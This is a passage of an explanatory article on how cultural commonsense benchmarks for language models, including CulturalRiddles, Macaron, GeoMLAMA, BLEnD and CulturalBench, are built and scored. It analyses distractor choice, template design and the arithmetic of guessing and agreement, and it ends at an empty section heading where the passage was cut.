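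Using Modern Standard Arabic prevents differences in dialect from affecting the comparison between countries, but people rarely joke or quote proverbs in this formal language, and Sadallah and colleagues accept that some cultural knowledge is hard to express in it. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) uses conversations in both the standard language and dialects. The model receives the country and region and picks the most suitable next line.

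### Riddles from 62 communities

Global PIQA's independently written questions still come with a wrong option, but *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives no options. Its 6,191 riddles were written by 167 volunteers from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, such as Spanish in Cuba. The target was 100 riddles per community, with ten on each of ten topics. Eight topics were the same for every community, and each community chose the other two.

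One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 is 9 November, the date of several turning points in German history. The answer is *Schicksalstag*, "day of fate", but some models answered with the attacks of 11 September 2001. The riddle tests historical knowledge more than everyday common sense, but it also depends on a way of writing dates that Germans hardly notice.

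Open answers make lucky guesses rare, but they take a lot of work to mark. Native speakers labelled 68,067 different answers, and about 47% of the answers eventually accepted as correct did not exactly match the reference answer. Marking by exact match alone would have put Claude Opus 4.7 in fifth place instead of third.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 79.4% of the riddles, but no model got above 22% in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. To test how much weak language ability contributed to low scores, Nguyen and colleagues gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the hardest communities. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models reached about 69% in communities with plenty of text online, so translation closed about a fifth of the gap. This figure is approximate, because a translation can lose clues and no native speaker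 reviewed the English answers. Still, weak language ability probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

The remaining possible sources of difficulty are local knowledge and the riddles themselves. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in difficulty, leaving aside differences between models. About 60% came from the individual riddle, 24% from the language, 13% from the community within a language and 2% from the topic. Most communities had only one or two writers, so the 24% and 13% include differences between writers as well as between places. For example, models averaged 46.3% on the Chinese riddles from Singapore and 28.5% on those in simplified characters from China, but readers cannot tell whether China's culture is harder for models or the writers there wrote trickier riddles.

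The writers may be one reason some sets are harder than others. In a survey of 76 of them, 46.1% said they had tested their riddles on AI tools to adjust the difficulty. A writer who discards riddles that a chatbot solves will produce a harder set than one who never checks, even if both know their communities equally well.

### Who decides what is common knowledge?

In all three benchmarks, a question counts as common knowledge if the writer and one or two colleagues say so. This is a low standard for a claim about a whole country, and CulturalRiddles chose it deliberately. It required another native speaker to find each riddle solvable, but it did not require that most people in the community could solve it. Only a third of the surveyed writers thought their riddles relied mostly on well-known facts, while 26% said mostly regional or local knowledge. The main results include no human baseline,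 so the 22% result for Mongondow may partly reflect riddles that many Mongondow speakers could not solve either.

A more demanding method is to ask residents open questions and see whether their answers agree. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people in each of five regions of India 611 questions about daily life. An answer counted as common knowledge in a region if at least four of the five people gave it in some form. Of the 611 questions, 515 had such an answer in at least one region.

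Regions often disagreed. Only 132 questions had an answer that people agreed on within each of the five regions, and that answer was the same across all regions for 52 of them, or 39.4%. For example, a typical game at a harvest festival is *jallikattu* (bull-taming) in the South but kite-flying in Central India. The comparison counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers about festive clothing, so 39.4% probably understates the agreement. Still, if a writer from Delhi wrote 100 questions about "India", many of the answers would be wrong for people in Chennai.

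Five people are also too few to measure agreement well. If a share *p* of a region's population would give a certain answer, the chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen people give it is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

When five people are asked and four must agree, a custom that 80% of people would name passes 74% of the time, and an answer that only 60% would give still passes 34% of the time. If 80% of people in every region would name the same custom, the chance of all five regions passing is only 22%. The small samples therefore partly explain why so few questions have agreed answers in all five regions. Asking 50 people and requiring 40 to agree would reduce the 60% answer's chance of passing to about 0.2%, but would cost ten times as much.

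It is easier to write questions that claim to represent a smaller group of people. COPAL-ID covers only Jakarta, and IndoCulture, a 2024 benchmark, names the province in each question. Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *No Shortcuts to Culture* that IndoCulture covers 11 provinces on six islands and marks whether each custom is specific to its province. Another team has written questions in Sundanese, a regional language of Java, as well as in Indonesian. Focusing on smaller communities brings writers closer to the people they represent, but it also requires more writers.

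### From common knowledge to trivia and stereotype

People who have to write a question that only locals can answer tend to choose what makes their community different, which may not be what its members mostly know. Permadi and colleagues turned IndoCulture's questions into two-step ones by replacing the name of the province with a clue. Some clues are familiar, such as the *tor-tor* dance for North Sumatra. But one of their examples is about a ceremony in the province with the third highest number of UNESCO World Heritage Sites. Few people know that ranking, so a model may fail on the clue even if it could answer correctly when given the province's name.

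Distinctive customs can also turn into stereotypes. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) distinguishes beliefs about a group from what the group does. For example, other Americans associate Midwesterners with calling fizzy drinks "pop", whether or not a particular Midwesterner says it. The paper applies this distinction to cultural "facts" collected from online text, where people mostly write down such associations. Native writers have better evidence of what people do, but they also know the stereotypes, and asking them for something typically Indonesian encourages questions about batik and ghosts.

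Zhou and colleagues surveyed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 on culture and language models. In 28% of them, the researchers admitted that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group, and in 14% they worried about recording stereotypes as knowledge. Blind review does not filter out stereotypes, because a reviewer from the same country will usually recognize the stereotyped answer and pick it. Asking residents what they themselves do, and how often, would be a better check.

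Because COPAL-ID favours locally distinctive content, a model could score badly on it and still be right about most of what happens on an ordinary day in Jakarta. For example, people in Jakarta know that a signalling failure makes trains late, but the reviewers rejected that example because people elsewhere know it too.

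## How do shared templates keep questions comparable across cultures?

One of Macaron's 100 templates is a question about the average travel time between two places by a given means of transport. A writer in Cairo can fill it in with two Cairo districts and the metro, and a writer in Bangkok with two Bangkok districts and the bus. Both questions require the same kind of estimate, but each answer depends on local knowledge that the city's residents usually have.

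Independently written question sets are hard to compare because of differences between their writers, and a shared template limits those differences. But the scores are comparable only if questions with the same structure are about equally difficult. Two benchmarks from 2022 had already tried parts of this approach.

### GeoMLAMA: the same questions about five countries

In *GeoMLAMA*, Yin, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked the same questions about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. Annotators from the five countries first listed topics that exist everywhere but have different answers in different countries, such as staple foods, date formats and the colour of wedding dresses. They avoided topics that involve local terms, such as the names of festivals, because a model might fail on a rare word. This left 16 broad concepts.

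The annotators then wrote English sentences with a slot for the country and a blank for the answer, for example about the usual colour of the dress at a traditional Chinese wedding. People who knew each country supplied the answers, and Yin and colleagues kept those that had majority support in a survey of 33 people. Google Translate put the sentences into Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili, and annotators corrected the results. Each sentence also has four paraphrases, because small changes in wording can change a model's answer. The benchmark's 3,125 prompts come from only 25 sentences per country, each in five languages and five wordings.

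All five countries share the same list of possible answers for a given sentence. The list for the wedding dress includes red, white, yellow, black and blue, so the Chinese answer (red) is a distractor in the American question, and the American answer (white) is a distractor in the Chinese one. The scoring also corrects for a model's general preference for certain words. Yin and colleagues compute the average log probability of an answer's pieces when the sentence names the country (*l*) and when it does not (*l*′), and score the answer by the difference:

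*s* = *l* − *l*′

If "white" is a likely word in any sentence about wedding dresses, both terms are high and largely cancel out, leaving the effect of naming the country.

The 11 models, all long outdated, mostly scored between 30% and 40%, which was 2 to 15 points above random guessing. They seldom did best on questions about a country when asked in that country's own language. For example, all 11 answered the questions about the United States best in Persian. Yin and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down what is obvious in their own country, so texts in other languages may mention it more often. Their evidence is a set of Wikipedia word counts, some as low as three, and it does not cover Persian. A quirk in the Persian wording could also explain why all 11 models did best in that language, especially since only 25 sentences were about the United States.

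GeoMLAMA keeps questions very similar across countries but excludes most of what made COPAL-ID Indonesian, such as the *KK* document and the idiom about biting one's fingers.

### JCommonsenseQA: the same recipe in Japanese

*JGLUE* (Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata, 2022), a collection of Japanese language tests, reuses the procedure behind CommonsenseQA but not its questions. The procedure starts from ConceptNet, a database of linked concepts in many languages. In the Japanese version, JCommonsenseQA, one group of concepts links "bullet train" to "station", "railway company" and "line". An online worker writes a question that only one of the three linked concepts answers, for example by asking where passengers board a train. Workers also add two more wrong answers, such as "airport" and "port".

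Some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer, so Kurihara and colleagues added checks. They removed groups that contained synonyms, which left 5,920 of 7,500. Workers wrote three questions for each remaining group, 17,760 in total, and 13,906 were left after the researchers removed badly formed questions and unsuitable distractors. Three other workers then answered each question. The researchers kept the 11,263 questions that at least two of them got right, then removed 14 more with a last filter.

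People scored 98.8% on the Japanese test questions, compared with 89% on the English CommonsenseQA. The best model of 2022 scored 84.9% on the Japanese questions, though models have since passed 90%. The 10-point difference between the human scores probably comes mostly from the extra checks, since Japanese workers presumably don't have more common sense than American ones. The English and Japanese scores are therefore not directly comparable, even though the two datasets were built in nearly the same way. Sakai and colleagues later used a similar method for mCSQA.

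### How Macaron's templates work

Like GeoMLAMA, Elsetohy and colleagues fix the question, but they allow the local terms that GeoMLAMA avoided. They wrote the 100 templates themselves. Each template has typed slots, such as [COUNTRY] or [FOOD1], with limits on what annotators may enter. Each also has one or more tags for the type of reasoning it requires and one or more for the aspect of culture it covers. The seven reasoning types are mathematical, commonsense, causal, temporal, logical, spatial and multi-hop, which means chaining two or more inferences, for instance from a symbol to a religion to a practice. The 22 cultural aspects include food, funerals, transport and folk tales. While refining the templates, the researchers removed those that were insensitive or would not work in other countries, and narrowed slots where a question could be ambiguous.

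Each of the 20 countries had two hired annotators, native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years. Each annotator received a share of the templates, wrote the stem and four options in English, and then translated them into the local language. The guidelines specified everyday knowledge rather than tourist facts or obscure trivia. Distractors had to come from the same culture so that a model could not find the answer by ruling out foreign options. The origin of the distractors also affects difficulty in BLEnD, another benchmark of everyday knowledge.

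Annotators were to keep a local name in the English text if translating it would lose its meaning. An Egyptian annotator should write *hawawshi* rather than "meat sandwich", but a Mexican annotator could translate *tianguis* as "flea market". Annotators could also flag and skip a template that made little sense in their country.

### One template in Japan and Greece

One published template reads: "In [CULTURE/REGION], how many days after death is [RITUAL/EVENT] traditionally performed?" The table shows how annotators in Japan and Greece might fill it in. These examples are illustrations, not questions from Macaron.

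| Part of the question | Japan | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual | the Buddhist service that ends the mourning period | the main Orthodox memorial service after the funeral |
| Key | 49 days | 40 days |
| Distractors | 7, 21 and 100 days | 3, 9 and 90 days |

The distractors are plausible because many are also days for remembering the dead. Japanese Buddhists hold services on the 7th and 100th days, and Orthodox Christians on the 3rd and 9th. A model therefore needs to match the right number to the right ritual, and a general association between 49 and Buddhism would help it with the Japanese question but not the Greek one.

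The template in this example can also give away the answer. The usual Japanese name for the service is *shijūkunichi*, literally "forty-nine days", and Greeks call theirs *ta saranta*, "the forty". If an annotator puts the usual name in the slot, the question reveals its answer in the local language but not to an English reader. The local version would then be much easier than the English one, despite having the same content. A rule against names that contain the answer would prevent this.

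### From one scenario to six test questions

Each filled template also yields a true statement containing the correct answer ("In Japan, the service that ends the mourning period takes place 49 days after death") and a false one containing a distractor, such as 100 days. Together with the multiple-choice question, these make three questions per scenario, or six in two languages. Filling 100 templates for 20 countries would have given 2,000 scenarios, but revisions removed 23. The remaining 1,977 give 11,862 test questions (1,977 × 6).

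The 11,862 items are not independent evidence. Each country has at most one scenario per template, so a comparison between two countries uses about 100 scenarios from each. A score of 70% on 100 multiple-choice questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

To check the questions, three more native speakers per country answered every multiple-choice question in the local language without seeing the answer key. All three chose the same option for 90.9% of questions on average, ranging from 87.0% in South Africa to 94.8% in China. This is high, since three people who each independently pick the usual answer 97% of the time would all agree on it about 91% of the time. When these speakers chose a different answer from the key, Elsetohy and colleagues discussed the question with them and the annotators, and sometimes changed the key.

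The 90.9% figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it is not a human baseline. Some verifiers may also have looked up answers. One template is used to ask how many provinces are smaller than a given province, which few people know from memory.

### How much worse are models in the local language?

Elsetohy and colleagues tested 21 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Their average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was:

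| Group | English (%) | Local language (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models with reasoning (3) | 82.4 | 81.1 | −1.3 |
| Closed models without reasoning (6) | 78.1 | 75.8 | −2.3 |
| Open-weight models (12) | 60.4 | 53.6 | −6.8 |

The small gap in the top row is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because all three are Google's Gemini models. The gap was −0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, +0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better in the local languages, and −4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last result is strange because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80.2% in both English and the local languages without reasoning, but only 70.1% and 65.9% with it. A technical problem, such as replies that broke off too early, seems a more likely cause than reasoning itself. Without this model, the group's average gap would be +0.2 points.

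The results for DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, are better evidence that reasoning can help. Its gap was −5.6 points without reasoning and −0.6 with it. Model size also seems to matter. The seven open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had an average gap of −8.8 points, compared with −4.0 for the other five entries. Two cheaper closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, had gaps of −6.7 and −5.3, similar to those of many open-weight models.

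Because both versions of a question have the same content, these gaps are better evidence of the effect of language than a comparison between separately written sets would be. But the annotators wrote in English first, so every local-language question is a translation and may contain translationese. Elsetohy and colleagues also had an AI model correct the spelling and grammar of the English text but left the local-language text unchanged. Both decisions could make the local versions slightly harder.

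*MultiNRC* (2025), a benchmark of difficult reasoning questions, used the opposite order, with native speakers writing questions in their own language and annotators then translating them into English. Models were still about 10% more accurate in English on mathematical questions with cultural content, so the advantage of English in mathematics does not seem to depend on writing in English first. On questions about cultural reasoning, accuracy did not differ much between the languages. These results do not show whether the writing order affects Macaron's gaps, because the two benchmarks use different questions and languages. A direct test would be to have one of Macaron's two annotators in each country write in the local language first.

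### Why are the counting templates so hard?

Accuracy varied enormously between templates. These are some of the easiest and hardest, with accuracy averaged over the models:

| What the template asks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The likely birthplace of a friend with a given last name | 92.5 |
| What clothes to pack for a place in a given month | 85.4 |
| What determines a feature of a traditional garment | 85.0 |
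| How many of four materials are untypical of a traditional item | 38.3 |
| How many of four gifts would suit a friend's wedding | 37.5 |
| How many provinces are smaller than a given province | 35.8 |

The five hardest templates all ask for a count. They may be hard mostly because each one combines four questions into one. A model that judges each gift correctly 80% of the time judges all four correctly only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), although two opposite mistakes can still produce the right count. Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to both recall local facts and calculate exactly, but counting to four is easy for a language model. The low scores therefore don't show that models are bad at arithmetic in a cultural setting.

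Comparisons between cultural aspects have a similar problem. Naming was the easiest aspect, at 92.5% accuracy. Accuracy on the template about last names was the same, so that is apparently the only naming template. Objects and units was the hardest aspect, at 52.9%, but one of its templates requires knowing how many of one traditional unit make up a larger one, which many locals may not know either. There are 7 × 22 = 154 combinations of reasoning type and cultural aspect but only 100 templates, so a difference between two aspects can easily come from the kind of reasoning their templates require.

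Several templates also go beyond common sense. One asks for the name of a president's first child, and even an annotator who follows the guidelines can't make that a question about everyday knowledge. Macaron is better described as a test of cultural knowledge and reasoning, with common sense as one part.

### Scoring true and false statements in pairs

With true/false statements, a model that always answers "true" gets 50%, the same as random guessing. To detect this, Elsetohy and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a scenario as correct only if the model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. The average over all models falls from 65.8% for single statements to 36.6% for pairs.

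Part of this fall would happen with any kind of guessing. Under the correction for guessing, 65.8% corresponds to knowing 31.6% of the answers and guessing the other 68.4%. If the guesses were coin flips, a model would get both statements right in a quarter of the unknown pairs, for a paired score of 31.6 + 17.1 = 48.7%. If it answered "true" whenever it did not know, it would never get an unknown pair right, and its paired score would be 31.6%. The actual paired score is much closer to 31.6% than to 48.7%.

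The two averages also reveal how often the models gave the same answer to both statements. Since one statement is true and the other false, giving the same answer twice always gets exactly one of them right. If *B* is the share of pairs with both answers right and *S* the share with the same answer twice, accuracy on single statements is *B* + *S*/2. This gives

*S* = 2 × (0.658 − 0.366) = 0.584

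The models therefore gave the same answer to both statements in about 58% of pairs, and got both wrong in only 5%. Ten open-weight models averaged 56.6% on single statements and 18.2% on pairs, so they gave the same answer twice in about 77% of pairs. The ten exclude DeepSeek V3.1, which is evidently grouped with the closed models in the paired results. The reasoning models, here three Gemini models and DeepSeek, scored 78.4% on single statements and 62.1% on pairs, so they gave the same answer twice in about 33% of pairs.

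In a 2026 master's thesis on Macaron, Elsetohy attributes the fall to a bias towards positive answers. That is plausible, but these averages don't show whether a model answered "true" to both statements or "false" to both. A model could also accept both without a general bias. If it associates Japanese mourning with both the 49th and the 100th day, it may answer "true" to each statement because the two are presented separately. Separate accuracy figures for the true and the false statements would show how strong the bias is.

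### Do the templates control difficulty?

The template evidently determines a good part of a question's difficulty, though this conclusion rests on a rough calculation. If templates had no effect and the accuracy of individual questions varied with a standard deviation of 25 points, averages over 20 countries would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points (25/√20), and the easiest and hardest of 100 templates would typically score around 80% and 52%. The actual extremes are 92.5% and 35.8%.

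The results for individual countries suggest that a shared template does not fully determine how difficult a question is. Across all question types, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.0% in Hindi, 87.2% in Italian and 82.3% in Japanese. GPT-5 scored 89.5%, 82.7% and 80.8% in the same languages. These models probably do not understand Hindi better than Italian. Perhaps Indian customs are unusually well documented in English, or perhaps the two Indian annotators chose better-known examples. With only one scenario per template and country, we cannot tell what caused the difference.

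Changing a question's local details can alter its difficulty even when the reasoning stays the same. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) took 1,198 English school mathematics problems and replaced the names, foods and places with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname, without changing the numbers or calculations. All 14 models were less accurate on the adapted problems, by 0.3% to 5.9%. The researchers see this as a sign that unfamiliar cultural content disrupts reasoning. Consistent with that, Mistral Saba, a model trained on more text from the Middle East and South Asia, beat some larger models on the Pakistani version.

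Some of the new problems were odd, however. In one original problem, two children sell chocolate bars door to door. In the new version, two people sell boxes of *sai bhaji*, a spinach and lentil dish, and the problem asks how many *sai bhaji* are in a box. A script had filled the slot from a list of Pakistani foods without checking whether people count or box them. Part of the drop may therefore come from strange questions rather than unfamiliar customs. Macaron's annotators could avoid such mistakes because they wrote each question as a whole and knew the foods.

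Even direct translation does not preserve difficulty very well. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the answers of 102 fairly small models to 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. They estimated the difficulty of each problem separately in each language, with a formula in which the chance of a right answer depends on the model's ability θ minus the problem's difficulty *b*:

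*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

They then compared the order of difficulty across languages using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the order is the same in every language and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. *W* was 0.544. The correlation between German and Russian was 0.72, but between French and Telugu it was only 0.19. The order changed because particular problems became harder or easier in one language, even after accounting for how difficult that language was overall. Test researchers call this differential item functioning.

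In a second set made up of exam questions, Dhar and colleagues found more agreement in science subjects (0.65) than in other subjects (0.56). Questions about funerals and wedding gifts are even further from science, and in Macaron the content changes along with the language. The order of difficulty therefore probably varies at least as much between Macaron's countries, though nobody has measured it.

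Some templates also suit certain countries badly. The one about last names makes less sense in Ethiopia, where people usually use their father's first name, or in Indonesia, where many people have only one name. Annotators could skip such templates, but Macaron still has 98 scenarios for Ethiopia and 95 for Indonesia. Nearly all the templates may work everywhere, but annotators also had a reason to make awkward ones fit, because Elsetohy and colleagues paid them $9 for every ten templates they completed.

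Having several annotators in each country fill each template would help to separate differences between countries from the effects of individual annotators' choices. If five Indian wedding-gift questions were all easier than five Italian ones, the difference would probably come from the countries rather than from one annotator's choice of gifts. At Macaron's rates, filling all 100 templates five times in each of 20 countries would cost about $9,000 in annotators' fees, compared with about $1,800 for filling them once.

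## How does the choice of wrong answers change a question's difficulty?

With a shared template, annotators choose the wrong answers, and their choice can make the same question trivial or very hard. Suppose a question asks what a guest wears to a wedding in Jakarta, and the correct answer is a batik shirt. A model can answer without knowing anything about Indonesia if the wrong answers are swimming trunks, pyjamas and a wetsuit. It needs to know much more about the country if they are a suit, a football shirt and a *baju koko* (a collarless shirt that Muslim men often wear to prayers), but some people in Jakarta would then object that guests wear suits too.

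### How CommonsenseQA got its distractors

Talmor and colleagues designed CommonsenseQA, the English set from 2018, so that word association alone would not be enough to answer its questions. They started from ConceptNet, the database of linked concepts also used for JCommonsenseQA. After discarding vague links such as "related to", they had about 236,000 linked pairs. They then formed groups in which one concept has the same kind of link to three others. In their example, "river" has a location link to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".

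An online worker saw the group and wrote three questions about a river. Each of the three concepts was the only correct answer to one of the questions. The worker then added two distractors to each question, picking one from ConceptNet and inventing the other.

| What the question asks | Key | Distractors from the group | Added distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where you can catch river water in an upright cup on a sunny day | waterfall | bridge, valley | pebble, mountain |
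| Where you can stand to watch falling water and stay dry | bridge | waterfall, valley | stream, bottom |
| Where you are if you cross the river with wet feet but a dry body | valley | waterfall, bridge | bank, island |

All three concepts go with "river", so the worker has to add a detail that fits only one of them. The cup is upright, so the water must come from above, and the sunny day rules out rain. Each concept is the correct answer once and a wrong answer twice, so a model gains nothing by favouring "waterfall". The method can also produce weak questions. Wet feet don't suggest a valley, even though people do cross rivers in valleys, and "bank" seems at least as good an answer. Two other workers checked each question, and Talmor and colleagues kept it even if only one of them chose the correct answer.

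CommonsenseQA tested how much the wrong answers mattered with a control called SANITY, which kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong answers with random ConceptNet concepts.

| Model (2018 or earlier) | Original distractors (%) | Random distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 55.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT (the first version) | 45.5 | 87.2 |
| ESIM with GloVe word vectors | 32.8 | 79.1 |
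| VecSim with ConceptNet word vectors | 29.1 | 54.0 |

People scored 88.9% with the original distractors, and BERT-large scored 33 points lower. With random distractors, BERT-large scored slightly above 88.9%, but no people took that version. VecSim picks the option whose word vectors (embeddings of single words) are most similar to the question's, without any reasoning. Random distractors nearly doubled its score, probably because its vectors came from the same database as the correct answers. With vectors from ordinary text, its score rose only from 22.3% to 26.8%.

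*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) compares random distractors with plausible ones written by a language model, using trivia and mathematics questions. The random distractors are the correct answers to other questions in the set. In one example, the question asks for a European country and none of the random distractors is a place, so a model can reject them all without knowing the answer.

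Talmor and colleagues also examined 100 questions to see which distractors misled BERT-large. The model got 77.7% right when a surface clue pointed to the correct answer, as in a question about having a good sense of something, where the answer is "humor". It got only 23.8% right when the correct answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met one of them. For example, when a question asks about enjoying something cool and sweet on a hot day, the correct answer is "eat ice cream", and the distractor "fresh cake" is sweet but not cool. These percentages are rough, since each covers a few dozen questions at most.

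A distractor that meets only one of a question's two conditions can be tempting and still clearly wrong. *RiddleSense* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) includes a riddle about something that has five fingers but is not alive. The answer is "glove", and the distractors include "hand", which has five fingers but is alive. To find such distractors, the researchers searched ConceptNet for concepts near both the question and the answer, then removed those too similar to the answer or too different from it. People solved 91.3% of the riddles, and the best model at the time solved 68.8%.

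### The arithmetic of elimination

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, each with *n* options. On the rest, it can rule out *e* distractors and guesses evenly among the remaining options. Its accuracy will on average be

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / (*n* − *e*)

If a model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions (*k* = 0.5) and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 62.5% if it can rule out no distractors when guessing, 75% if it can rule out two and 100% if it can rule out all three. The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model can rule out none (*e* = 0), so an accuracy of 75% would give an estimate of 0.67 for *k* instead of 0.5.

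The formula roughly estimates how weak the random distractors in CommonsenseQA were. If BERT-large could rule out none of the original distractors, its 55.9% accuracy corresponds to answering about 45% of the questions without guessing. To reach 92.3% with random distractors while still answering only that 45% without guessing, it would have to rule out about 3.8 of the four distractors on the remaining questions.

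Distractors can also lower a model's score below what it would get by guessing at random whenever it does not know the answer. If one distractor states a common mistake and the model chooses it in all those cases, accuracy is *k*, or 50% in the example. A model with the same knowledge can therefore score anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on the distractors.

Results on law exams suggest that adding distractors can lower scores by more than the loss of lucky guesses explains. In *LEXam* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% with four options per question and 35.6% with 32. Fewer lucky guesses alone would have lowered its score only to about 59%. Some of the extra options may have been tempting, or the model may have been relying on elimination, which is harder with a long list. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same with four options (58.6% and 57.5%), but 16.0% and 24.9% with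 32. A set with few or weak distractors can hide such differences between models.

Some of a question's options may add little to its difficulty. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, ask for distractors that are incorrect, plausible and different from one another. They should differ because one piece of information can eliminate several similar distractors. Someone who knows that wedding guests in Jakarta don't wear beachwear can reject swimming trunks, a wetsuit and a sarong-and-sandals outfit together, which leaves only the batik shirt.

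Raina and colleagues measure the plausibility of distractors (wrong answers) by the share of probability that a reading model assigns to them. On English exams for language learners, this share rose from 11.9% at an intermediate level to 40.9% at an advanced one. However, a difficult passage would also lower the probability assigned to the correct answer, so this measure cannot show whether the distractors themselves made the questions harder.

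### Why foreign options are easier to dismiss

In questions about culture, a model can often eliminate an option by recognizing where it comes from. Suppose the Jakarta wedding question offers a batik shirt, a kilt, a *hanbok* (Korean traditional dress) and a *sherwani* (a long South Asian coat). A model with no information about Indonesian weddings could still match batik to Indonesia and score 100% with *k* = 0. Macaron avoids this by requiring distractors from the same culture as the correct answer.

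*BLEnD*, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions, takes most of its wrong answers from other places. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked native speakers from each place to propose questions and kept 500 that made sense everywhere, such as one about common snacks for preschool children. Five people from each place then answered every question in their own words, giving up to three answers each. When asked which holiday families reunite on, four of the five Americans said Thanksgiving, all five Azerbaijanis said Novruz, and all five South Koreans named both Chuseok and Lunar New Year.

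The short-answer test counts a model's reply as correct if it contains any answer that people from that place gave. In the multiple-choice test, which is only in English, the correct option is the most frequent local answer. The distractors are answers that at least two people gave in other places, with at most one from each place. GPT-4 removed candidates that meant the same as a local answer or were broader or narrower than one, as "fruit" is broader than "apple". It also made up distractors when there were too few candidates.

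The table compares GPT-4's scores on both tests in English. The middle column shows what its short-answer score would be if it picked at random among four options for each question it could not answer.

| Place | Short answer (%) | With blind guessing (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.2 | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| China | 70.9 | 78.2 | 93.7 |
| West Java | 55.7 | 66.8 | 87.9 |
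| Assam | 54.1 | 65.6 | 71.8 |
| Ethiopia | 46.0 | 59.5 | 66.5 |
| Northern Nigeria | 37.7 | 53.3 | 76.4 |

In all six places, GPT-4 did better on multiple choice than blind guessing would explain, partly because Myung and colleagues left out questions without a typical answer and the remaining ones were easier. But the gain from short answers to multiple choice varies a lot between places. GPT-4's scores for West Java and Assam differ by less than two points on short answers and by 16 on multiple choice. Its score for Ethiopia is 8 points higher than for Northern Nigeria on short answers but 10 points lower on multiple choice.

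Myung and colleagues emphasize that the two tests agree, with a correlation of 0.98 between the average English scores for each place. The tests show a similar overall pattern, but a comparison of two particular places may still depend on which test is used.

The foreign distractors may explain West Java's large gain. Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 often wrongly gave *seblak*, a famous spicy dish from the region, as its short answer to questions about food in West Java. On a multiple-choice question, however, the correct answer is usually the only option from West Java, so a model can often be right by picking whatever sounds West Javanese.

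Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) show how much such associations can help a guesser on *CulturalBench*, a set of 1,696 four-option English questions about 45 countries and regions. Their program ignored the question and picked the option whose embedding was most similar to that of the country's name. It scored 40.4%, compared with a chance level of 25%. In the elimination formula, this is equivalent to ruling out about one and a half of the three distractors.

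CulturalBench's writers deliberately used American customs as wrong answers. Their guidelines give the example of when children in Germany typically start drinking alcohol, with the options 14, 16, 18 and 21. The correct answer is 14, and 21 is there to make the question harder for a model that ignores the country and applies American rules. But if writers use such wrong answers regularly, a model can learn to reject whatever is normal in the United States, which makes the questions easier.

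Distractors from a neighbouring culture are probably harder to dismiss than those from a distant one. GPT-4 often answered BLEnD's questions about North Korea from a South Korean point of view, so a South Korean distractor should mislead it more than a Mexican one. In BLEnD, Myung and colleagues combined the available distractors in every possible group of three, so the same question and correct answer appear many times with different distractors. One could therefore test this prediction by comparing GPT-4's accuracy on the North Korean questions with and without a South Korean distractor.

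Scores also depend on how many distractors each question has, because every combination of three makes a separate version of the question. Ten distractors give 120 versions, so some questions count far more than others. Holidays and leisure account for 18% of the short-answer questions but 58% of the multiple-choice questions about Iran.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) draws on both distant and neighbouring cultures for its distractors and labels each one by the mistake it represents. Of its 888 distractors, 292 interpret Igbo customs through Western assumptions, for example about the nuclear family. Another 174 substitute customs of the Yoruba or Hausa, two other large Nigerian peoples, and 256 describe a custom only superficially. The labels show which kinds of mistake a model makes, but raw counts could mislead because some types of distractor are more common than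 others. A model that guessed at random would choose Western distractors about 1.7 times as often as Yoruba or Hausa ones. A fair comparison would divide the number of times the model chose each type by the number of times the test offered it.

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) requires at least one wrong answer based on a plausible misreading, such as assuming that a symbol means the same thing everywhere. It excludes questions with uninformative options like "None of the above".

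Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, mix local and foreign distractors in questions about the 22 Arab League countries. One distractor is the opposite of the correct behaviour in the same country, and two describe behaviour in other countries. This prevents a model from finding the correct answer just by matching it to the country, but the model may still be able to narrow the choice to the two opposites. If one option is to take off your shoes and another is to keep them on, one of them is probably correct. A model could score 50% by guessing between them, without any knowledge of the country. Testing models on the options alone would show whether they can use this shortcut.

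### Judging each option separately

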